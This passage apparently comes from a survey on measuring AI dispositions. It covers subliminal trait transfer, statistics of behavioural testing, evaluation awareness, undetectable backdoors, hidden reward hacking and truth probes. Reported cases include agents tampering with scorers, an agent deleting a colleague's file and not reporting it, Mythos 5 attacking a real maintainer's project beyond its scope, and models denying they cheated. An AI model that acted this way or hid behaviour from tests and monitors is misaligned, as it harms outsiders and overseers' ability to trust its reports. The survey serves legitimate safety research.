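However, a direction that carries a trait in one set of parameters can have a different effect in another, even if the two networks initially behave identically. If training adds 1 to the first unit's outgoing weight in the two-unit network from the discussion of uniqueness, the output at x = 1 rises from 5 to 7. Adding the same δ to the version with its units swapped strengthens the other unit instead, and the output rises only to 6.

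### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They start with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is given a trait, for example through an instruction to love owls, and then generates sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that mentions the trait, and the student trains on the rest. The student then answers "owl" more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal. The effect mostly disappears when teacher and student start from different models.

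#### The argument from a single step

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about one small step of gradient descent, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend to longer training. Suppose that teacher and student both start at θ₀, and that the teacher takes one small step to reduce L, a measure of how far a model is from having the trait. If ε is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of L at θ₀, the teacher's parameters change by

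Δ = −ε∇L

On an unrelated input x, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The student now takes a step of size η to bring its outputs on x closer to the teacher's. With the usual squared error, its parameters change by about

ηJᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying this change by ∇L gives its approximate effect on the student's own L:

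change in L ≈ −(η/ε) × ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation L falls or stays the same. When L falls, the student moves towards the trait, even though x is unrelated to it. L stays the same only if JΔ is zero, meaning that the new trait does not affect the teacher's outputs on x.

A model with one adjustable parameter w shows why the shared start matters. For an input x, it produces a trait output of 2wx and an unrelated output of 3wx. Two copies, a teacher and a student, start at w = 1. Training moves the teacher's w to 1.1, which raises its trait output at x = 1 from 2 to 2.2. The student is trained only on the teacher's unrelated output at x = 2, which is 6.6, while its own is 6. One step of size 0.01 raises the student's w to 1.036, which raises its trait output at x = 1 from 2 to 2.072.

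Suppose another student has a trait output of −2wx but is otherwise the same. Training on the same number also brings its w to 1.036, but its trait output goes from −2 to −2.072, away from the teacher's. Training on the teacher's number increases w slightly, and the effect on the trait depends on the rest of the network.

#### Tests on small networks

The argument covers only one training step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether it applies over a whole training run. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same starting parameters, learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.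 Although the student never saw a digit during training, it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each training step, the researchers compared the direction that would improve the copying with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the part of each update that favoured digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still copied the extra outputs just as well. A tiny, persistent bias in the updates therefore caused the whole effect in this network.

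How much passes from teacher to student depends on what the student copies. Li and colleagues show that few extra outputs limit the transfer, and that random noise works better than structured images because it activates more of the network. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested transfer through more ordinary outputs. They taught a network to recognise both digits and clothes, then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and had a student copy only the teacher's outputs for digits. A narrow ordinary network passed on about 41% of the confusion, but convolutional networks, which are designed for images, passed on almost none. In the terms of the argument above, JΔ was close to zero in the convolutional networks for the part of the change that produced the confusion.

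#### Language models

In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student mainly as a shift in activations along a single direction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher's average activations, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the student's own shift after training removed more than half of its new preference.

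This also explains why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested sixteen animals. For four of them, adding the corresponding direction to the original Qwen model never made it prefer that animal, and neither did training on the teacher's numbers. To see why the starting model matters, they checked whether steering a model helps it predict numbers from a teacher with the same trait. Steering reliably helped when the teacher was the same model. But steering the model OLMo with its own directions made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, because a trait such as loving cats shifts each model's choice of numbers differently.

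Nief and colleagues consider the effect an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred best with adapters of rank 8 and a preference for eagles with rank 64, while full fine-tuning transferred neither. Blank and colleagues agree that the effect needs low-rank training in language models, and find that it also needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweigh the signal.

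The context used in training also affects which dispositions appear later. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, with Qwen's standard system prompt in the context. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without the prompt, it mentioned them in 13%. The student had learned a preference for wolves only in certain contexts, so an investigator who left out the prompt would have found little sign of it.

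"Artefact" is a fair word for subliminal learning in the small language models, where the effect comes and goes with settings that a developer might choose for unrelated reasons. It is too strong for subliminal learning in general, because the digit network also showed the effect, with no adapter and all of its weights trained. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how such settings affected Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because the company does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

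*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits form clusters, so a teacher meant to have one trait can also pass on others in the same cluster. Students first learn what similar traits have in common, and the differences between the traits emerge later in training.

#### What the numbers carry

The number sequences contain a rough description of how the teacher differs from the starting parameters it shares with the student. The student's preference for owls comes from that description combined with the shared parameters, so a student with different starting parameters may not acquire the preference from the same sequences.

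Parameters therefore carry traits in a fairly definite sense. A trait corresponds to a displacement from a particular starting point θ₀, and another model can acquire it without anyone copying the parameters, as long as that model starts at or near θ₀ and imitates outputs that the displacement affects. Screening the training data for bad content will not catch such a trait, because the data contains none. It would be more useful to know which model generated the data and whether that model shares an origin with the one being trained.

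## What behavioural tests can show about dispositions

When a trait passes from one model to another through number sequences, people reading the training data can't find any sign of it, but it can still show in the model's behaviour. Developers and outside testers learn much of what they know about a model's dispositions by running it many times and counting how often it behaves in a given way. The behavioural version of the detectability claim is that a feasible number of runs is enough to detect a disposition.

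### Estimating a rate

A behavioural test estimates D(B, C), the average probability of a behaviour B over a weighted class of contexts C. An investigator samples contexts from C according to their weights, runs the model one or more times on each, and has a judge, usually another language model, decide whether each answer is an instance of B. The estimate is the share of answers judged to be instances of B.

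The margin of error depends on more than the number of answers. Suppose a model lies 40% of the time in half of all contexts and never in the other half, so D is 20%. With n contexts and m answers to each, the estimate has a variance of

0.04/n + 0.12/(nm)

where 0.04 reflects the differences between contexts and 0.12 the randomness of sampling within them. A thousand contexts with one answer each give a 95% margin of about ±2.5 percentage points. A hundred contexts with ten answers each give ±4.5 points for the same number of answers, and no amount of further sampling from those hundred contexts would bring the margin below ±3.9.

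A larger sample doesn't remove the errors of the judge that labels the answers. If behaviour B occurs in 0.1% of answers and the judge wrongly reports it in 1% of the others, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and about 90% of those reports are wrong. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the simple task of deciding which of two opposite actions, both specified in advance, a model's advice supported. They checked 100 of its labels by hand and agreed with every one.

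### When no test fails

A hundred correct labels don't show that a judge never makes mistakes. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 100 labels, the bound is about 3%. For a model that shows no failures in 3,000 independent trials, it is about 0.1%. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular assistant can reach a million uses quickly. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

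An upper bound on a model's failure rate can be far too low if the trials are not independent. Suppose a model always fails in 1% of contexts and never in the rest. A tester who samples 30 answers in each of 100 contexts has 3,000 trials, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contexts is bad. The tester would then see no failures and, treating the trials as independent, report an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A sample of 3,000 separate contexts would almost certainly include some bad ones.

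The bound also applies only to contexts like those in the test. If no context is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, because each context's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of k. With k = 10, the bound of 0.1% becomes 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. If some contexts occur in use but never in the test, such as those that contain a secret password, no value of k is large enough, and the test sets no limit on what the model does in those contexts.

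### Answers that change between samples

Many safety benchmarks put each request to a model only once. Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* measures how often a model's answers to the same request differ in compliance. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each request from every model, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received answers with different labels.

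A model's answers to the same request can get different labels even if its disposition hasn't changed. If a model always has a 5% chance of complying with a request, whatever the settings, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 answers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some of the label changes also came from the settings or the judge. When Larsen varied only the seed, labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. In 9 of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times, the judge still labelled the copies differently. The results also depended on where the line between categories was drawn. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average share of requests whose labels changed across all 20 answers from 24.9% to 11.4%.

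Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B show how often a smaller sample gives a different label from the majority of five answers at one temperature:

| Answers sampled | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.2% |

These figures look slightly better than they should because the sampled answers are among the five that form the majority. The majority answer is also the wrong measure for someone worried about misuse. A model that complies 5% of the time is labelled "refuse" by majority, but a user who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Larsen estimates that the median number of attempts needed to get full compliance was just two, counting only requests that drew it at least once.

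The instability was concentrated in requests where people might also disagree about the right answer. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89% had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. An average over both kinds would describe neither well. All four models are small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are as unstable.

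### Differences between models

Chance doesn't explain all the variation in test results. The security company Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each agent by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

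In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

Even if one treats the 25 scenarios as a random sample from a wider class of tasks, the 95% margin of error is at most about ±19 points for the highest cheating rate and ±3.5 points for the lowest. The gap between these two rates is therefore good evidence of a stable difference between the two models on tasks of this kind. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is much weaker evidence. A model's developer is not a reliable guide to its cheating rate either, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

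A score of 0.8% could also come from a model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The score combines different dispositions, since an agent that deletes a colleague's file may be careless, while one that tampers with its scorer has found a way to look successful.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on ordinary tasks predicts conduct when more is at stake. This view has some support from Anthropic research, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Gray Swan's rates don't test it, because they come only from ordinary tasks. A model might be careless on low-stakes tasks and careful on high-stakes ones, or the reverse.

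Other models looked much more alike on a different test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability and published the results in July 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Three OpenAI models cheated in 67, 60 and 54 of 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the difference between 67 and 54 could easily be chance, so the order of the three models means little.

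### What models say and what they do

Testers need to check a model's account of its own behaviour against what it does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in AISI's cheating study would not admit to cheating when asked. A question about a task and the task itself are different contexts, and a model's answers in one need not match its conduct in the other.

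Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models for four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires as tendencies in giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a general tendency to recommend doing so. They then used a language model to turn each tendency into scenarios with two possible actions. Three people checked each scenario, and 2,262 remained. Each model answered every scenario 20 times at temperature 1, with instructions to recommend one action and not hedge.

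The models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. The models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Their self-descriptions may be wrong, but they may also be accurate, because a general maxim leaves room for exceptions. A person can believe in thinking before acting and still tell a friend to book a flight today. In either case, the questionnaire is a bad instrument for predicting the advice.

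Even where ten human raters split almost evenly between the two actions, a typical model recommended the same one in more than 90% of its answers. These models therefore have strong dispositions to advise in particular ways, which researchers can easily detect from twenty samples but not from a questionnaire.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* and got a more favourable result. They established which entities five leading models preferred, using two independent methods that agreed closely, and then looked for signs of those preferences in three kinds of behaviour. The instructions did not tell the models to act on their preferences.

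The five models' preferences affected their behaviour in two of the three areas. All five gave advice about donations that favoured the entities they preferred, and all five refused requests more often when the requests concerned entities they liked less. In the third area, the quality of their work, the results were mixed. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models were less than one percentage point more accurate for preferred entities, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. The researchers found no effect on complex tasks for agents.

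The results on task quality are relevant to concerns about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They suggest that a preference strong enough to shape a model's advice need not affect how well it works, though the study didn't measure sandbagging itself. Small effects are also hard to rule out. It takes about 7,200 questions per group to distinguish a difference between 89% and 90% accuracy from chance, and running that many long agent tasks is expensive.

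The two studies don't contradict each other. Slama and colleagues compared preferences between entities with advice about such entities, while Taubenfeld and colleagues compared general maxims with particular dilemmas. A model's statements probably predict its behaviour better the closer their subject is to the decision it faces. But in an incident at AISI, even a statement about the action itself failed to predict it.

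#### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software project of a real person who was not involved in the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some of the model's safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. In its reasoning, the model had treated the project's maintainer as a simulated character.

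If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the episode without internet access. During long tasks, software replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary to limit the length of the context. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was real, and let the model continue with simulated results. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

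After about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. The rate dropped, to 3 out of 25, only when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack. The instruction therefore greatly reduced attacks when the added evidence had not, although with 25 samples the true rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

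Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models compared that did not. The result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. These results all come from variations on a single episode, so they describe a narrow class of contexts.

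Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the behaviour of Mythos 5 as a kind of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models used about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have that file too. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more than any other model, including less capable ones, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

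The pattern suggests a bias towards finishing the task, but it doesn't show whether the model represented the maintainer as real during the attack. The model may have done so and attacked anyway, or the long task may have led it to a different conclusion from the one it reached when asked directly. The written reasoning alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because it is another output of the model under investigation.

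### A theorem about models that recognise tests

The gaps between test and use discussed so far come from bad luck or poor design. A model that responds to signs of being tested creates a gap that is harder to close. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about such models in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*.

In this theorem, an alignment hypothesis H is a complete account of how a model would act in every possible interaction. An evaluation regime E is a test procedure that can reach only a finite set of interactions. The model also receives a signal Z, such as a phrase typical of test instructions, that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on Z. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if every possible set of test results is as probable under one as under the other.

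The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only in the finite set of interactions that E can reach.
2. The possible hypotheses include some on which the model's behaviour depends on Z.
3. Two different hypotheses, H and H′, agree on everything in that finite set and disagree elsewhere.

It follows that no behavioural test with regime E can tell H from H′.

The proof calculates the probability of a test transcript, which for a given value of Z is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies. The evaluator's procedure fixes the probabilities of the messages, so they are the same under H and H′. The third assumption makes the probabilities of the replies the same too. The products are therefore equal, and they stay equal after averaging over the values that Z takes in the test. Every transcript, and any score calculated from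 transcripts, has the same probability under both hypotheses, however many times the test is repeated.

#### How much is new

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything a test can reach, the test can't distinguish them. This holds even for a model that knows nothing about tests, such as one that misbehaves only after an obscure password. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that a finite body of evidence always fits more than one theory. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the connection and compares the result to a familiar limit of software testing, where passing the tests shows nothing certain about the parts of a program they never run.

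Behavioural tests that can't single out one hypothesis can still rule out others. Suppose a tester gives a 90% probability to a model being reliably safe, 9% to its being openly unsafe, and 1% to its being unsafe only outside tests. The model then passes a long series of tests that an openly unsafe model would certainly fail. The probability that it is reliably safe rises to 90/91, or 98.9%, and the probability that it is unsafe only outside tests rises to 1.1%. The tests were useful because they ruled out open unsafety, but the odds between the two remaining hypotheses are still 90 to 1. Those odds have to be based on something else, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

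Evaluation awareness makes it harder to dismiss the hypothesis that a model has a flaw its tests have missed. Random sampling may eventually find a context that triggers an ordinary hidden flaw. But if the flaw appears only when there are no signs of a test, no test that carries those signs will reveal it. Training might produce such a flaw, because a developer who corrects bad behaviour only when tests reveal it rewards the model for behaving well in tests.

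Santos-Grueiro built a small language model to show that a real network can satisfy the theorem's hypotheses. It behaved one way when its instructions contained a particular sign of evaluation and another way when they contained a sign of ordinary use, and it made no errors on new requests. The outputs were harmless labels. When the signs were reworded, the model produced the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two thirds of cases. The model shows that a network can contain such a switch, but not that ordinary training produces one. The switch was also fragile enough that a test with varied wording could reveal odd behaviour.

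#### What better tests recover

Santos-Grueiro's simulation of agents crossing a grid with patches of lava shows how much a varied test can achieve. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, they are there only half of the time. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a dangerous shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the failure rates were:

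| Agent | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The test can't distinguish the agents, but the second agent's failures in use must come almost entirely from the half of layouts without guardrails, where it fails about 97% of the time. A tester who removed the guardrails from even one layout would very probably see it fail. The theorem still holds for the larger test, but the remaining hypotheses must depend on some other cue. Varying the test helps more when testers are better at guessing which cues matter.

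Making tests realistic works against all cues at once. Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference V between a model's behaviour in tests and in use by

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

where R is the regime, test or use, and I(Z; R) is the information that the model's input carries about it. A simpler bound makes the idea easier to see. Suppose a behaviour is 30 points more common in tests than in use. Someone who sees equal numbers of each, and guesses "test" whenever the behaviour occurs and "use" otherwise, will be right 65% of the time. In general, if the best possible guesser would be right a fraction q of the time, the rate of a behaviour can't differ by more than 2q − 1.

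When tests and use look exactly alike, q is 50% and the failure rates in the two must be equal. But if q is only 55%, the rates can differ by up to 10 points, so a model with a failure rate of at most 0.1% in tests could still fail in 10.1% of uses. Small imperfections in realism can therefore matter far more than the number of trials. The surest way to make the contexts match is to study a sample of actual use, but this reveals failures only after they have happened.

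### How often models recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also provide recent measurements of awareness. They placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often the models went on to try to deliver an attack against an outsider. They also classified the main reason that the models gave in their reasoning when they stopped short:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
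|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models with a rate of zero probably have different dispositions. If GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met or expected obstacles, it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The obstacles would then be masking its disposition to attack.

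During a behavioural test, a model may attack more freely if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real harm, and the test would then overestimate the danger. But the model may hold back if it thinks someone is checking its alignment, so the test would underestimate the danger.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, though the attacks would have been outside its instructions even in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays of the July incident.

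Good results are hard to interpret when a model suspects that it is in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The later Anthropic models attacked far less, but they raised it much more often. They may be better aligned or better at recognising this kind of test, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not think their data can separate the two explanations. An experiment that kept the task the same and changed only the signs of a test would address the question more directly.

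Counting the suspicions in a model's written reasoning can also understate its ability to recognise a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, but it had mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2%. Neither percentage measures evaluation awareness in Santos-Grueiro's sense, which requires the model to behave differently because of signs that it is being tested.

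Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says that it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. This is a strong reply to the objection that harming a simulated person harms nobody, and that a model which correctly recognises a simulation has therefore done nothing wrong.

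## What internal evidence can show about dispositions

AISI's replays left open whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as a real person during the attack. Anyone with the model's parameters could rerun the episode and record every activation. If a model's parameters, architecture and way of running fix both its dispositions and its internal activity, then full access to them is in principle enough to find the answer, though finding it is much harder than recording the activations.

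### Why access is not enough

The parameters of the two-unit network in the discussion of uniqueness are enough to work out its output for every input without testing it. Its graph has three straight pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units that occurs. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and language models have far more than 300 units.

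Anyone who has a language model's parameters can therefore calculate p(y | x; θ, a, r) for any context x. But a disposition D(B, C) is an average over all the contexts in C, and the only known way to estimate that average for a large model is to run the model on a sample of them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, conclude that open weights reduce the resources experiments require but don't make experiments unnecessary, because there are too many prompts to test them all.

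Someone can know exactly how a device works and still be unable to find what triggers it, as with the lamp that scrambles its input before comparing it with a stored number. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains certain simple networks can plant behaviour that no efficient procedure can detect, even from the parameters. The proof assumes that a lattice problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve, which nobody has proved.

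Most models aren't built by someone using cryptography to hide a backdoor, and access to a model's parameters still gives an investigator a lot of useful evidence. The investigator can read the model's written reasoning, look for patterns in its activations, and change those activations to see how the model responds.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users often don't see this text, but it is the easiest kind of internal evidence to understand. If a model writes that a program's tests check only three inputs, and that it will make the program return the right values for those three, an investigator can learn of the trick without having to find it in the finished code.

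The value of this evidence depends on how the model was trained. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

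Over the course of the run, the terms that go with open discussion of shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Meanwhile the features of solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% *more* frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start correspond to 126 at the end:

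| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter. On these figures, the number of openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, so much of the 61% drop probably reflects a change in how the model wrote about hacks, not only in whether it mentioned them.

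In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the process that set the rewards, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The percentages come from one small run and may be very different for a large model. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A stated intent to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, but its absence is weak evidence of honesty, since even at the start of the run about one hack in nine went unmentioned. Models also differ in how much they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

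### Training and reading a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. To train a truth probe, researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false. They record the activations h at one layer and position, and then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

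w · h + b

is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The model's own parameters don't change. Afterwards the researchers can calculate the score for a new statement and read off "true" or "false".

Lee and Kondor explain that researchers keep probes simple because a complicated classifier might learn to solve the problem by itself, and its success would then show little about the network. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Suppose that two activations have the same sign for true statements, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs for false ones. No linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly, but the product of the two activations separates true from false perfectly. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that simple probes which multiply activations together scored 0.17 to 0.20 higher than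 linear ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Testing whether the reading matters

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. It may find information that is present in the activations but has no influence on the answer. To check, researchers remove the probe's direction v (scaled to length 1) from the activations as the model runs:

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩ v

If the model's answers depend on this direction, they should change.

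A hypothetical model has two final activations, and its score for answering "true" exceeds its score for "false" by twice the second activation. For the statement "The Sun goes round the Earth", the activations are (−1, −1), and at temperature 1 the model answers "true" 12% of the time. When the model is prompted to play a medieval scholar, both activations become 1 and the figure rises to 88%. A probe that reads only the first activation gives "false" before the change and "true" after it, so it seems to track the model's opinion. But removing the probe's direction from the new activations leaves (0, 1), and the model still answers "true" 88% of the time.

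*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) reports something close to this in real models. Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to play a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labelled 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500 as true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The readings of their truth probes also moved towards "true", but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised the rate from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would leave the rate at about 57%.

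Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer, in case the other probes were in the wrong place. Its readings correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism. Because Ghosh tested only linear probes, a truth representation of another form could still be responsible.

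These results matter for lie detection. A detector built on a truth probe flags statements that the model affirms but the probe classifies as false. It would not flag the scholar's falsehoods, because the probe classifies them as true. That may be the right result for an actor in a role, who isn't lying to anyone, but the detector would also miss a model that misled a user by slipping into a persona. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use the example of a model that plays Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA to ask whether such a persona changes only the model's words or also what it represents as true.

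Personas also affect probes for other traits. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the active persona. Researchers usually train their probes on the default Assistant, so the probes may work worst when the model has drifted away from it, which is when monitoring matters most.

Changing activations along a direction is not a reliable test of a concept either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer a model towards one task but, added together, steer it towards an unrelated third task. If directions corresponded to concepts, adding a vector at greater strength would produce more of the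 same behaviour, and adding two vectors would combine their effects. An investigator who adds "the honesty vector" and sees a change has learned only what that vector does at that strength in the contexts tested.

### Models trained to lie

Measuring how well a lie detector works requires models that are known to state the opposite of what they believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that many models trained for this purpose don't meet that requirement. If a model trained to give a false answer now represents that answer as true, a detector that reports no lie is correct, but the experimenters will count it as a failure.

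Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 reasoning models to lie, and could confirm the models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. They tested four lie detectors: two probes, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's outputs, and a language model that judges the written reasoning. They also tested the detectors on 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that lied because a prompt gave them a motive. All four detectors worked better on the more capable of these models. On the 13 models trained to lie, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but this was partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

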